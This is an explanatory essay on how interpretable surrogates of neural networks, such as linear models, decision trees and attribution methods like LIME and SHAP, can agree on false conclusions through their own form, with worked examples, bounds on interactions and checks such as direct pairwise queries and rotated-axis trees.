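# When interpretable surrogates agree because of their own form and not because of the network

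## How a family of surrogates can agree on something false

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable weights, which an automatic training process sets. Anyone who has the weights can compute the network's output for any input, but the weights do not provide an explanation a person can follow of why one input produces a high output and another a low one. A common remedy is to fit a much simpler model, called a surrogate, to the outputs of the network or one part of it, and to read that model instead. Weighted sums of the inputs and short decision trees are familiar examples.

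Usually many different surrogates imitate a network about equally well, and they can contradict each other. *Interpretable and Explainable Surrogate Modeling for Simulations* (2026), a survey of stand-ins for engineering simulators, warns that equally accurate surrogates can attribute the same behaviour to quite different inputs. One precaution is to fit many surrogates and believe only what holds in all of them. This protects well against the arbitrary choice of one surrogate, but not against an error that all of them contain because they have the same form.

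### Fidelity and the tolerance set

A surrogate family is the set of all models of one form from which the surrogate comes, for example all linear models or all decision trees of depth four. Write f for the network, G for the family and g for one of its members. Fidelity is how closely g's output matches f's on a stated set of inputs, and a common measure is the share of variance explained:

R² = 1 − (average of (f(x) − g(x))²) / (variance of f(x))

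A fidelity of 1 is a perfect match, and 0 means that g does no better than a constant equal to the network's average output. Eshbaugh (2025), in *Faithful to What?*, computed the fidelity of the best linear surrogates for several small networks. It was 0.92 for a network that predicts medical insurance costs and −0.01 for one trained on the curve x·sin(x) for x between −4 and 4. Fidelity also depends a good deal on the stated set of inputs. On a network for Californian house prices, trained on the middle 80 percent of incomes, a linear surrogate had a fidelity of about 0.65 in that range and 0.29 among the tenth of homes with the lowest incomes.

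The tolerance set holds every member of the family that is faithful enough:

T(G, ε) = { g in G : L(f, g) ≤ ε }

L is the loss of g against the network, for instance 1 − R², and ε is the threshold. Researchers call this the Rashomon set, after Akira Kurosawa's 1950 film in which four witnesses give different accounts of the same encounter.

Much depends on whether the threshold ε is absolute or relative. An absolute threshold is fixed without regard to the family, such as "R² of at least 0.9". A relative threshold admits everything within a margin δ of the family's best member, ĝ, so that ε = L(f, ĝ) + δ. *A Study in Rashomon Curves and Volumes* (Semenova, Rudin and Parr, 2019) uses the relative form. *Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set* (2026) measures from the best observed loss, which is often the only baseline available. *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful* (Fisher, Rudin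 and Dominici, 2018) measures from a reference model chosen beforehand. It also mentions an absolute version, but includes the reference model in that set so that it is not empty.

When surrogates are meant to imitate a network, an empty set is sometimes the right answer. The curve x·sin(x) itself, used in place of Eshbaugh's network with inputs spread evenly from −4 to 4, is an example. It has the same height at x and −x, so the best straight line through it is flat, with an R² of 0. An absolute threshold of 0.9 rejects every line, which correctly indicates that no straight line imitates the curve well. A relative threshold with δ = 0.02 instead keeps lines with slopes between −0.076 and 0.076. None of these lines rises or falls by more than about 0.6 over the whole range, while the curve spans about 4.8. They all show x having almost no effect, even though the curve's height depends only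 on x.

### The consensus rule

*Partial Order in Chaos* (Laberge, Pequignot and colleagues, 2021) turned the cautious policy into an explicit rule: "only consider statements on which all models with good performance agree". A statement is a consensus when it is true of every model in the tolerance set. The paper's statements are about feature attributions, which are numbers that divide a prediction among the inputs.

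Their opening example shows the rule working well. They trained five small networks on data from a formula in which two inputs, x₁ and x₂, have symmetrical roles, a third, x₃, matters less, and a fourth has no effect. At the point they examined, four of the networks gave x₂ more importance than x₁. The fifth reversed the order, and it had the second-lowest error. Averaging would have wrongly ranked x₂ first. The rule leaves x₁ and x₂ unranked relative to each other but correctly ranks both above x₃.

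Laberge and colleagues require every model to agree, so even 999 models out of 1,000 sharing a property is not enough. One reason is that rankings built from majorities need not be transitive. The other is that the single exception also met the threshold for a good enough model, so its existence alone puts the claim in doubt.

Each of their three applications uses one class of models: additive spline regressions for house prices, kernel regressions (smooth, flexible curves) for criminal risk scores, and random forests (averages of many decision trees) for incomes. The definition does not require a single class. Semenova and colleagues allow a space that mixes linear functions, polynomials and step functions, and Poiret, Grigis and colleagues (2023), in *Can we Agree?*, look for consensus among good models of many kinds, from logistic regression to boosted trees. But a single class is the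 natural choice because the computations that make the rule exact depend on the class.

Laberge and colleagues define the set with an absolute threshold, but in practice they always choose that threshold relative to the best model, so a family that fits badly would still pass. They allow 200 dollars of error above the best for houses, 2 percent above the minimum loss for risk scores, and about 0.03 above the best error rate for incomes.

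Their study is mostly about models of data. An analyst might adopt any of the good models, so the models themselves are of interest, and a statement true of all of them can hardly mislead about them. Applying the rule to surrogates of a network means fitting them to the network's outputs instead of to data. The network is not one of the surrogates, so they can all agree on something false about it.

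The risk scores are already such a case. They come from COMPAS, a proprietary system that American courts use to estimate the chance that a defendant will reoffend. Laberge and colleagues could not inspect it, so they fitted kernel regressions to its published scores and compared two defendants. In every member of the tolerance set, the defendant's age, 22, raised the score and mattered most, while race contributed positively in some members and negatively in others. The typical error was about two points on a scale of one to ten. They warn against reading the result as fact about COMPAS, since their surrogates had seven inputs and COMPAS uses 137 factors. According to *Interpretable Machine Learning* (Rudin, Chen and colleagues, 2021), the news organisation ProPublica made this mistake when it found race important in an approximation to COMPAS and took it to be important in COMPAS itself.

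Fisher and colleagues, who had studied COMPAS the same way, state the assumption that would justify drawing conclusions about COMPAS from its surrogates. It is enough for the family to contain at least one well-performing member that relies on race and sex as much as COMPAS does, even if COMPAS itself is not in the family. More generally, if every member of the tolerance set has a property, and at least one member matches the network on that property, then the network has it too. This inference is valid, but it depends on the second condition, which counting members cannot establish.

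### Three sources of false agreement

When that condition fails, the result can be a family artifact, a consensus that comes from the family's form or from how people fit it, and that the network does not support. This can happen in three ways.

Built-in agreement is agreement on a property that every surrogate in the family has, whether or not the surrogate is faithful to the network. For example, if a network multiplies two inputs, every linear surrogate will show them acting separately, because a weighted sum has no term that combines them. Rudin and colleagues count model form among the constraints people impose to make a model readable. The choice of form therefore reflects the reader's needs, and people commonly make it before they know anything about the network.

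Agreement by projection arises when a family's closest approximations to the network all miss the same feature of it, as the flat lines fitted to x·sin(x) do. The linear family can disagree about whether x matters, because it contains steep lines as well as flat ones, but no steep line comes close to the curve. An absolute threshold on fit rules out this case but doesn't solve the problem. Suppose a network computes x₁ + 0.2·x₂², with both inputs independent and normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1. The best linear surrogate reaches an R² of 0.93 and gives x₂ a weight of zero, and no linear surrogate with an R² of 0.9 or more gives x₂ a weight above 0.17 in absolute value. When x₂ goes from 0 to 3, the network's output rises by 1.8, while the output of any surrogate with an R² of 0.9 or more changes by at most 0.5.

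Agreement by selection occurs when the surrogates people have found share a property because the penalty, the search or the starting point favoured it, even though equally faithful surrogates without it exist. For example, suppose a network depends equally on two inputs that are nearly copies of each other. A search that prefers short models and always tries the left-hand input first will keep returning surrogates that use only that input.

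Selection is a danger because people rarely see the whole tolerance set. *Practical Attribution Guidance for Rashomon Sets* (2024) notes that nobody can enumerate it in general and that most work samples or approximates it. Laberge and colleagues avoid this difficulty for additive and kernel regressions, where the set is an ellipsoid and a formula gives the highest and lowest attribution in it. For random forests, they grew 1,000 trees and considered every forest made of at least 798 of them, so any two of these forests share at least 596 trees. In all these forests, gender counted for almost nothing in one woman's predicted income, and they suggest that a company could argue in court that there is no chance any of its models relies on gender. That argument goes too far, because although they repeated the procedure with five fresh batches of trees and got very similar curves of error against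 usefulness, they grew every batch the same way.

### What unanimity is worth

Scientists have long taken agreement between imperfect models as a sign of truth. The biologist Richard Levins wrote in 1966 of finding truth at "the intersection of independent lies". This practice, known as robustness analysis, assumes that if a sufficiently heterogeneous set of models yields a property, the real phenomenon very likely has it too (*Grounds for trust*, 2019). *Robustness and the Event Horizon Telescope* (2024) discusses the objection that varied models are only alternative ways of doing the same thing, and that at most one of them could be working properly. It answers that a model can be adequate for a purpose without being true. Either way, a single family of surrogates is not heterogeneous in the respects that its form fixes.

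Probability makes the point exact. Let P be the property in question. The evidence that unanimity supplies is the ratio

(probability of unanimity on P if the network has P) / (probability of unanimity on P if the network lacks P)

The odds one should give P afterwards are the odds one gave it beforehand multiplied by this ratio. A ratio of 20 is strong evidence for P, while a ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged.

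When agreement is built into the surrogates' form, and at least one surrogate fits the network within the tolerance, the surrogates agree with probability 1 whether or not the network has the property they show. Linear surrogates, for example, will all show inputs acting separately, even if the network multiplies them. Someone who starts at even odds on whether the inputs act separately therefore stays at even odds, however many linear surrogates agree.

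Projection usually leaves the ratio above 1. Suppose the claim is that some input has almost no effect. If nine in ten of the networks in which the input does matter would show a slope, the surrogates have a one in ten chance of all showing a negligible slope when the claim is false, and the ratio is about 10. If most of the relevant networks respond symmetrically to the input, as x·sin(x) does, the ratio falls towards 1. With selection, the ratio depends on the search. A search that returns the property whatever network it is given makes the ratio exactly 1, even though surrogates in the family can disagree. Interpreting agreement therefore requires an estimate of the denominator, the probability that the surrogates agree when the claim is false. It can sometimes be measured directly by running the same procedure on a null network, one known to lack the property, and checking whether the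 surrogates still agree.

A defender of surrogates can reasonably reply that their fidelity is evidence about the network even if their agreement is not. If a linear surrogate reaches an R² of 0.92, then all the non-linear behaviour of the network on the tested inputs, including curvature and interactions, accounts for at most 8 percent of the variance of its output. There is also an exact bound for interactions alone. This limits how far the network can depart from the linear form, whether or not linearity was built into the family.

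The reply is correct, and the ratio can account for it. Under an absolute threshold, linear surrogates can be unanimous only if at least one of them passes. Suppose, for illustration, that a linear surrogate reaches a fidelity of 0.9 on eight in ten networks whose inputs act separately, with curvature preventing it on the other two, and on two in ten networks whose inputs interact. Finding one such surrogate then multiplies the odds that the inputs act separately by 4, and finding a thousand more like it leaves those odds unchanged. Under a relative threshold the best surrogate always passes, so a report that all near-best surrogates agree no longer provides the factor of 4. Only the fidelity figure can restore it.

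How reassuring a fidelity of 0.92 is depends on what the remaining 8 percent contains. Eshbaugh's insurance network explained 87 percent of the variance in actual costs, while a linear model fitted directly to the data explained 78 percent. The surrogate with a fidelity of 0.92 explained 67 percent, so it missed what made the network better than a simple model. The bound also applies only to outputs, and a network may produce nearly linear outputs through internal steps that are nothing like a weighted sum.

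Fidelity is also an average, so it can hide large differences between surrogate and network on a few inputs. If the two differ by at least k standard deviations of the network's output on a fraction p of inputs, then pk² is at most 1 − R². With an R² of 0.92, they could still differ by two standard deviations on one input in fifty, or by nearly nine on one input in a thousand.

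## Linear surrogates and the agreement that features act separately

Every linear surrogate represents the inputs as acting separately, even when the network combines them. Two inputs interact when the effect of changing one depends on the value of the other. Tsang, Rambhatla and Liu (2020), in *How does this interaction affect me?*, use a formal version of this idea, in which two inputs do not interact if the function is a sum of two parts, one that does not depend on the first input and one that does not depend on the second. A function without any interactions is additive, meaning it is a constant plus a separate function of each input.

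### A network that multiplies two inputs

Suppose a network computes f = x₁ + x₂·x₃, where the inputs are independent and uniformly distributed between −1 and 1. Because the inputs are independent, the linear surrogate with the smallest squared error gives each input a weight equal to its covariance with f divided by its variance. For x₁ this weight is 1. For x₂ the covariance is the average of x₂²·x₃, which is zero because x₃ averages zero, and x₃ gets a weight of zero for the same reason. The best linear surrogate is therefore x₁. The variance of x₁ is 1/3 and that of x₂·x₃ is 1/9, so the R² is (1/3)/(4/9), or 0.75.

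Now admit every linear surrogate whose mean squared error is within 0.01 of the best. A surrogate with intercept b and weights w₁, w₂ and w₃ exceeds the smallest error by

b² + ((w₁ − 1)² + w₂² + w₃²) / 3

Every member of this tolerance set gives x₂ a weight of at most √0.03, or 0.173, in absolute value, and gives x₁ a weight at least 5.6 times as large. Under the consensus rule, an analyst would report that x₂ hardly matters. But the network computes x₁ + x₂ when x₃ is 1 and x₁ − x₂ when x₃ is −1, so in both cases it responds to x₂ as strongly as to x₁. The linear fit gives x₂ a weight of zero because it averages the two opposite slopes.

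The small weight on x₂ is agreement by projection. The agreement that x₂ and x₃ act separately is built-in agreement, and a more flexible curve for each input would not remove it. The best additive surrogate follows the average output at each value of x₂, and that average is constant, so the surrogate's R² is also 0.75.

### How much interaction a fidelity figure rules out

The additive surrogate misses a quarter of the variance, which is exactly the variance of x₂·x₃. This can be proved for any network with independent inputs.

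Let f₀ be the average output. For each input i, let fᵢ(xᵢ) be the average output when that input has the value xᵢ, minus f₀. These terms sum to the additive function A = f₀ + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + …, and the remainder is r = f − A.

First, r averages to zero at any fixed value of a single input. At a fixed xᵢ, the average of f is f₀ + fᵢ(xᵢ) by definition. The average of A is the same, because the inputs are independent and so its other terms still average to zero when xᵢ is fixed. Therefore r is uncorrelated with every function of a single input, and so with every sum of such functions.

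Now take any additive surrogate g. Its error is f − g = r + (A − g), and A − g is a sum of functions of single inputs. Since r is uncorrelated with it,

average of (f − g)² = average of r² + average of (A − g)²

The best choice is g = A, which leaves an error equal to the variance of r. The remainder r is zero when f is additive and otherwise consists only of interactions. *On Shapley value for measuring importance of dependent inputs* (2016) gives the fuller decomposition, in which the variance of f is a sum of variances, one for each set of inputs. *Variance-based sensitivity analysis for stochastic chemical kinetics* (2013) derives the best approximation and its error for any chosen collection of these sets.

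The proof also shows that the error of any additive surrogate is at least the variance of r. Linear surrogates are additive, so 1 − R² for any of them is an upper bound on the share of variance due to interactions. This bound has three limitations.

Interactions that occur only on rare inputs hardly affect R². Suppose a network computes x₁, plus 2 whenever x₂ and x₃ both exceed 0.9, with the inputs distributed as before. Both exceed 0.9 on one input in 400, and the best linear surrogate has an R² of 0.97. On those inputs the interaction raises the network's output by 2, as much as moving x₁ across its whole range would. Even the best additive surrogate raises its output there by only about 0.2.

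The proof also fails when inputs depend on each other. Suppose a network computes only x₂·x₃, where both inputs are normally distributed with mean 0, variance 1 and a correlation of 0.9. The product equals ½[x₂² + x₃² − (x₂ − x₃)²], and (x₂ − x₃)² is usually small because the inputs stay close together. An additive surrogate that drops this term and outputs about ½(x₂² + x₃²) reaches an R² of 0.99, even though the network only multiplies its inputs.

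Mathematicians have extended the decomposition to dependent inputs. *Hoeffding decomposition of black-box models with dependent inputs* (2023) requires, among other things, that no perfect functional dependence links the inputs. Ferrere, Bousquet and colleagues (2026), in *Generalized Functional ANOVA*, construct the terms explicitly for continuous inputs confined to a bounded box. In the extended decomposition, an interaction term is uncorrelated with the effects of its own inputs but not necessarily with those of others, so the variances of the terms need not sum to the total variance. The extension does not repair the bound either, because in the example with a correlation of 0.9, a correct decomposition still assigns 99 percent of the variance to separate effects.

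Finally, the bound covers only the distribution used to measure fidelity. A network that computes x₁ + max(0, x₂ + x₃ − 2) equals x₁ as long as no input exceeds 1, so the linear surrogate x₁ has an R² of exactly 1 there. Raising x₂ and x₃ together from 0 to 2 increases the output by 2, but raising only one of them while the other stays at 0 changes nothing.

### The linearity score

Eshbaugh calls the R² of the best linear surrogate the linearity score and uses it to summarise how nearly linear a network is on the tested data. A score near 1 means the network is nearly linear there, within the limits just described, but the score doesn't measure how accurately the surrogate predicts real outcomes. On his housing network, the surrogate imitated the network about equally well for homes in the middle range of incomes and for the tenth of homes with the highest incomes, with a score of about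 0.65 in both groups. In the middle range, the surrogate predicted prices worse than the network, with a typical error of 0.72 against 0.52. Among the high-income homes, where the network itself was less accurate, the surrogate predicted prices better, with an error of 0.84 against 0.93.

His insurance result needs more caution. The surrogate explained 11 points less of the variance in costs than a linear model fitted directly to the data, and Eshbaugh attributes the shortfall to useful structure in the network that the surrogate does not capture. But if both are least-squares fits on the same data, non-linearity cannot cause this gap, because the difference between the two linear models is the linear model that best predicts the network's errors. An 11-point gap would mean that a linear correction could explain most of the 13 points of variance that the network left unexplained. More likely,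 the network had an easily corrected error, or the fits were inexact or used different samples.

A low score is ambiguous as well, because both curvature and interactions lower it. Fitting an additive surrogate alongside the linear one separates the two. With independent inputs, the rise in R² from the linear to the additive surrogate measures curvature, and the variance the additive surrogate leaves unexplained measures interactions.

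### When the inputs do act separately

The opening example of Laberge and colleagues shows why the distinction matters. Their formula is

f = −8·cos(x₁ − x₂)·cos(x₁ + x₂) + 1.5·x₃

with a fourth input that has no effect. All four inputs are normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1, and x₁ and x₂ have a correlation of 0.75. The formula looks like an interaction between x₁ and x₂, but a standard identity turns the product of cosines into a sum, and f becomes −4·cos(2x₁) − 4·cos(2x₂) + 1.5·x₃. The function is additive, so linear surrogates are right that the inputs act separately. They are wrong about which inputs matter.

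The reason is symmetry, as with x·sin(x). Changing the signs of both x₁ and x₂ leaves the cosine terms and the input distribution unchanged, so f has zero covariance with x₁ and with x₂. The best linear surrogate is therefore 1.5·x₃. It accounts for 2.25 of f's variance of about 23.0, so its R² is about 0.10.

Near-best linear surrogates all give the same ranking. A linear surrogate that gives x₁ or x₂ as large a weight as x₃ has a mean squared error at least 0.68 higher than that of the best linear surrogate, a difference equal to 3 percent of the variance of f. With a margin of 0.02 in R², as in the earlier example of x·sin(x), the tolerance set excludes such surrogates, so every linear surrogate in it ranks x₃ first.

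Laberge and colleagues explained their five networks at the point where every input equals π/2. A linear surrogate's attribution for each input there is the input's weight times π/2, so x₃ comes first in attribution as well. The networks' average attributions were 4.65 for x₂, 3.90 for x₁ and 2.23 for x₃. The formula gives 4.54 for both x₁ and x₂, and 2.36 for x₃. The networks' typical errors were between 0.47 and 0.62, on a target with a standard deviation of 4.91, so linear surrogates of the networks would closely resemble those of the formula. They would all rank x₃ first, although it is third in the networks' average attributions and in the formula's.

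Here too, a relative threshold admits surrogates that an absolute one would reject. An analyst who reads only the ranking would not see that these surrogates miss nine-tenths of the network's behaviour.

### Eight explanation methods from one family

Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022) showed in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?* that eight popular methods for explaining single predictions all fit a linear surrogate to the network around the input in question. Agreement among these methods looks like independent evidence because their origins are quite different, ranging from game theory to calculus. But each one minimises the average loss between network and surrogate over random changes to the input. The methods differ only in the kind of random change, called the neighbourhood, and in the loss, which is either squared error, comparing outputs, or gradient matching, comparing slopes.

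The last column below shows the result of applying each method to the network x₁ + x₂·x₃ at the point where all inputs are 1. Switching an input off means setting it to 0.

| Method | Neighbourhood | Loss | Attribution to x₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vanilla Gradients | Added noise, shrinking to nothing | Gradient matching | 1 |
| SmoothGrad | Added noise | Gradient matching | 1 |
| C-LIME | Added noise | Squared error | 1 |
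| Gradient × Input | Whole input scaled by a factor just below 1 | Gradient matching | 1 |
| Integrated Gradients | Whole input scaled by a factor between 0 and 1 | Gradient matching | ½ |
| LIME | Inputs switched on and off at random | Squared error | ½ (with a wide neighbourhood) |
| KernelSHAP | The same, with weights from game theory | Squared error | ½ |
| Occlusion | Single inputs picked out at random | Squared error | 1 |

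All eight methods give x₁ an attribution of 1 and treat x₃ exactly like x₂. The joint effect of x₂ and x₃ is 1, which some methods divide equally and others count twice. None can represent that the effect of x₂ depends on x₃. Tan, Hooker and colleagues (2018), in *Considerations When Learning Additive Explanations for Black-Box Models*, compared several additive explanations and found that each distributes interaction effects differently. In their user study, machine learning practitioners worked well with additive explanations and did not trust them less for being too simple.

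With images, the effect can be more extreme. LIME divides an image into patches, switches patches on and off, and fits a weight to each. In *What Does LIME Really See in Images?*, Garreau and Mardaoui (2021) analysed a detector that outputs 1 if every pixel of a shape is lit and 0 otherwise. If the shape spreads over p patches, each patch gets a weight of about 1/2ᵖ⁻¹. With four patches, each weight is 1/8, as if every patch contributed a little, although hiding any one of them turns the detector off. If all the altered images count equally, this linear surrogate has an R² of 4/15. Garreau and Mardaoui also proved that LIME's explanations depend linearly on the network, and found that on smooth networks they resemble Integrated Gradients summed over each patch, so agreement between the two methods adds little evidence.

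Han and colleagues applied seven methods to a network that predicts life expectancy. SmoothGrad and Vanilla Gradients gave similar explanations, and the other five resembled one another, because the first two return slopes and the other five return slopes multiplied by the input's value. A majority vote would have counted only how many methods multiply by the input. Methods can also agree on something false because they share a neighbourhood. For a network that computes sin(x), LIME, KernelSHAP and Occlusion explain the output at x = π by comparing it only with the output at x = 0. Both outputs are 0, so all three assign x a contribution of zero, even though the network's slope at π is −1.

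Disagreement between methods can be more useful than agreement. If a network is additive, changing one input from 0 to its present value has the same effect whatever the other inputs are, so Occlusion, LIME, KernelSHAP and Integrated Gradients must all return that effect, apart from sampling error. If they differ by more than that, as they do in the table, the network has an interaction. The methods can also agree when there is an interaction. At the point (1, 1, 0), all four give x₂ and x₃ an attribution of zero, although the network still multiplies them. Disagreement is common in practice. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) cites a comparison of six methods on four tasks, in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. It traces such differences to five choices that users seldom state, including the reference input and the distribution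 of the changes.

*Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2025) casts more doubt on agreement as evidence. It considers all the functions a network might be computing, given its prediction at one point, and calls an explanation informative if adding it leaves a less complex set of candidates. The gradient at a point is not informative if the network could be computing any differentiable function, and SHAP explanations are not informative if the model could be any decision tree. To be informative, they need either extra assumptions, such as small gradients and little curvature, or shallow trees, or a certificate that the explanation holds throughout a neighbourhood. Agreement between explanations at a single point does not establish any of these assumptions.

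In *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026) tested whether attribution methods that agree also predict the effects of interventions. They trained small classifiers, called probes, to read the sentiment of film reviews from the internal activations of GPT-2 Small, an early language model, after a sparse autoencoder had rewritten the activations as 32,768 features. They changed features one at a time and measured how the model's preference for "wonderful" over "awful" shifted. On a non-linear probe, SHAP, Integrated Gradients and Gradient × Input ranked 116 features similarly, with correlations between 0.42 and 0.80. The methods' correlations with the size of the measured effects were only 0.20 to 0.28, and none detectably predicted the direction. On a linear probe, the three methods reduce to the same formula, so they agreed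 perfectly, but they were no more accurate.

The attributions explain the probe, while the interventions measure the language model, which may use the features differently from the probe. The result therefore doesn't reflect only the quality of the methods. Still, it is a direct example of methods agreeing with each other much better than with the model people use them to study.

### Surrogates that can contain interactions

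One remedy is to use a family of surrogates that can represent interactions, so that its members can differ about them. Tan and colleagues found that surrogates with explicit interactions tended to imitate their black-box models more accurately than additive ones did. *Converting MLPs into Polynomials in Closed Form* (Belrose and Rigg, 2025) derives formulas for the best linear and quadratic approximations to feed-forward networks, the type used inside language models. A quadratic contains a term for every pair of inputs, so it reproduces x₁ + x₂·x₃ exactly. The paper's quadratics explained over 95 percent of the variance in the networks' outputs, even at the end of training.

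With hundreds of inputs there are too many possible interactions to include them all. *SPEX* (2025) and *ProxySPEX* (2025) search for the few that matter in a language model's response to its input. *ProxySPEX* relies on the observation that an interaction among several inputs usually comes with interactions among fewer of the same inputs. It fits boosted decision trees and extracts the interactions from them. In its comparisons, the fidelity of sparse linear surrogates levelled off, and methods that accounted for interactions found inputs with more influence on the output. The bound predicts this ceiling for a network with substantial interactions, although curvature cannot contribute to it when each input is only present or absent.

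### Querying the network directly

The simplest check needs no surrogate. Choose an input x and a reference input, and run the network four times: on x, on x with input i set to its reference value, on x with input j set to its reference value, and on x with both changed. Then compute

Δ = f(x) − f(x with i changed) − f(x with j changed) + f(x with both changed)

If features i and j do not interact, f is the sum of a part that ignores i and a part that ignores j. Changing i doesn't affect the first part, so its four values in Δ cancel in pairs, and the second part cancels in the same way. Therefore, if Δ differs from zero by more than rounding error, i and j interact.

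For x₁ + x₂·x₃, with x₂ and x₃ both at 1 and a reference of 0, Δ is 1 − 0 − 0 + 0 = 1. Four runs refute the conclusion, shared by all linear surrogates in the tolerance set, that the features act separately. For the formula of Laberge and colleagues, with x₁ and x₂ at π/2 and a reference of 0, the cosine part gives 8 − 0 − 0 + (−8) = 0, as it should for an additive function. The check also works on the correlated inputs where the bound failed. If a network multiplies x₂ and x₃, changing one without the other reveals the interaction, even if the two usually move together.

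The query also relates to the bound. For independent inputs, the average of Δ² over random inputs and references is four times the total variance of the interaction terms that contain both i and j. In the product example the average is 4/9, so these terms have variance 1/9, which is the variance that the additive surrogate missed.

A Δ of zero is much weaker evidence about an interaction than a non-zero one. Tsang and colleagues give max(0, x₁ + x₂) as an example of an interaction. Δ is 2 − 1 − 1 + 0 = 0 between the point (1, 1) and a reference of (0, 0), because the function is a sum there. With a reference of (−1, −1), it is 2 − 0 − 0 + 0 = 2. The values of the other inputs matter too, since a network that multiplies three inputs shows no interaction between two of them while the third is zero. Testing every combination of the other inputs is infeasible, so Tsang and colleagues test each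 pair in two settings, with the other inputs all at their actual values or all at the reference. They assume that no interaction of more than three inputs needs a mixture of the two settings to be detected. Covering every pair of 100 inputs takes 5,051 runs of the network per setting.

Changing one of two correlated inputs also produces combinations that may have been rare in the network's training data. When x₂ and x₃ have a correlation of 0.9 and x₂ is 1, x₃ = 0 is about two standard deviations from its expected value. The network's output there is real behavior, but it may reveal little about how the network behaves on ordinary data.

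Δ is also rarely exactly zero for trained networks. Li, Jaekel and Dellen (2026), in *Learning nonlinear interactions and cross-feature couplings with product-unit residual networks*, averaged the size of Δ over many inputs for networks trained on a formula with ten inputs, only one pair of which interacts. That pair accounted for 31 percent of the total over all 45 pairs in an ordinary network, and 61 percent in a network with built-in multiplication. The query measures what a network has learned, including small interactions absent from its training formula, so a useful test has to measure the size of an interaction as well as detect it.

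## Decision trees and the agreement that the network uses thresholds on single features

A decision tree can represent the interactions that every linear surrogate misses. It first tests whether one feature is above a threshold, such as x₃ > 0, and sends the input down one of two branches. Each branch can then test another feature, so the effect of x₂ may depend on x₃. Every path ends in a leaf, which holds the tree's output, a single number or answer. Such trees are axis-aligned, meaning that each test cuts the input space perpendicular to one feature's axis. Together the cuts divide the space into boxes, and the output is constant within each box.

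A decision tree's form determines much of its behavior before anyone fits it to a network. Its output can change only at thresholds on single features, so a small change to an input has no effect unless it crosses a threshold, and the output stays constant beyond the outermost thresholds. Agreement among trees on any of these properties is built-in agreement.

### A diagonal boundary

Suppose a network answers yes when x₁ + x₂ is above 0 and no otherwise, and its inputs are spread evenly over the square where both features lie between −1 and 1. Fidelity here is the share of inputs on which the tree and the network give the same answer. The network's boundary is the diagonal from the top left corner to the bottom right. A tree that splits once, on x₁ at 0, disagrees with the network on two triangles of area ½ each. The square has area 4, so the tree's fidelity is 75 percent.

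A tree does better with a staircase boundary. It divides the range of x₁ into n equal columns and splits x₂ in each column at the height where the diagonal crosses the middle of the column. The tree is wrong on two triangles per column, each with legs of length 1/n. Their combined area is 1/n² per column and 1/n over all n columns, which is 1/(4n) of the square. With five columns, the error is 5 percent, and the tree has nine splits and ten leaves.

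No tree with ten leaves can do better. A tree gives one answer for each box, so if the diagonal crosses a box over a horizontal distance d, the tree is wrong on an area of at least d²/2, because at least that much of the box lies on each side of the diagonal. In a tree with L leaves, these distances add up to 2 across at most L boxes. The total error is smallest when every distance is 2/L, so the tree is wrong on at least 1/(2L) of the square. Matching the network on 99 percent of inputs therefore takes at least 50 leaves, although the network's rule is a single inequality.

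Every tree that matches the network on at least 90 percent of the square splits on both features, because a tree that uses only one feature matches on at most 75 percent. This agreement is correct, since both features matter to the network. It was also not guaranteed, since the family includes trees that use only x₁. The trees that match on at least 90 percent also all have thresholds on single features, but the network's only threshold is on the sum.

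The consensus rule removes only part of this error. The five-step staircase splits x₁ at −0.6, −0.2, 0.2 and 0.6. Swapping the two features' roles gives an equally faithful tree that splits x₁ at −0.8, −0.4, 0, 0.4 and 0.8. The two trees have no threshold in common, so an analyst who follows the rule will not report any particular threshold but will still conclude that the network has thresholds somewhere on x₁.

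The size of a faithful tree is better evidence. A very small tree with high fidelity suggests a boundary nearly parallel to an axis. For example, if the network answers yes when x₁ + 0.1·x₂ is above 0, a single split on x₁ matches it on 97.5 percent of the square. If the tree needs more and more thresholds on the same features to improve its fidelity, the boundary is probably slanted or curved.

A tree with high fidelity can also respond wrongly to small changes in its inputs. Suppose the network returns x₁ + x₂ itself, and a tree cuts each feature's range into four equal intervals, which takes 16 leaves. Its R² is 1 − 1/16, or 0.94. Raising x₁ by 0.1 always raises the network's output by 0.1, but the tree's output usually stays the same and jumps by 0.5 when the change crosses a threshold.

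None of this is a problem when each input is either on or off, since there is only one place to put a threshold and no small change to make. Sokol and Flach (2020), in *LIMEtree*, fit regression trees to an image classifier's responses as they cover and uncover segments of a picture, and they guarantee perfect fidelity under certain conditions. Trees can also represent overlap between the effects of segments. In one photograph, LIME's linear surrogate gave two neighbouring segments weights of 0.4 and 0.3, but uncovering the second segment alongside the first raised the classifier's probability for "Eskimo dog" only from 77 to 81 percent. What the trees agree on still depends on how the analyst covers a segment. When Sokol and Flach used solid black instead of each segment's average colour, the classifier's top answer for the first segment alone became "Siberian husky".

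### Rotating the axes

The staircase disappears if the tree receives u = x₁ + x₂ and v = x₁ − x₂ as inputs instead of x₁ and x₂. This change turns the axes by 45 degrees and rescales them, so one split on u at 0 matches the network everywhere. The network is the same, so the staircase's nine splits came from the tree's restriction to thresholds on x₁ or x₂ alone.

An analyst can test for this by rotating the inputs to the trees, leaving the network's outputs unchanged, and comparing the fidelity of trees with the same number of leaves. The features need a common scale first, because a rotation adds them together. If a network answers yes when x₁ is above 0, one split is exact in the original axes, while the best single split in the rotated axes is wrong on 25 percent of the square. With many features, the analyst doesn't know in advance which direction to try, but can use a number of random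 rotations. Thresholds on single features are credible if trees in the original axes match the network clearly better than trees of the same size in random axes.

Grinsztajn, Oyallon and Varoquaux (2022), in *Why do tree-based models still outperform deep learning on tabular data?*, used random rotations to investigate why ensembles of trees predict better than neural networks on tabular data. They took 15 classification datasets with numerical features and at most 10,000 training rows each, and gave every feature a bell-shaped distribution. Then they rotated the training and test data together and measured each model's accuracy. After rotation, the networks outperformed the trees. Only the Resnet, a feed-forward network with connections that skip layers, was unaffected. The other models lost accuracy, but they lost less when the researchers removed the less important half of the features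 before rotating. The paper shows the accuracies in charts and does not give the size of the drop in the text.

Later experiments had similar results. In *ExcelFormer* (2023), rotation reduced the accuracy of tree-based models more than that of networks, even a network designed to be sensitive to the original axes. In the rotation experiment on particle-physics data in *Back To The Roots* (2023), boosted trees did no better than chance once three noise features were added, while networks stayed above chance.

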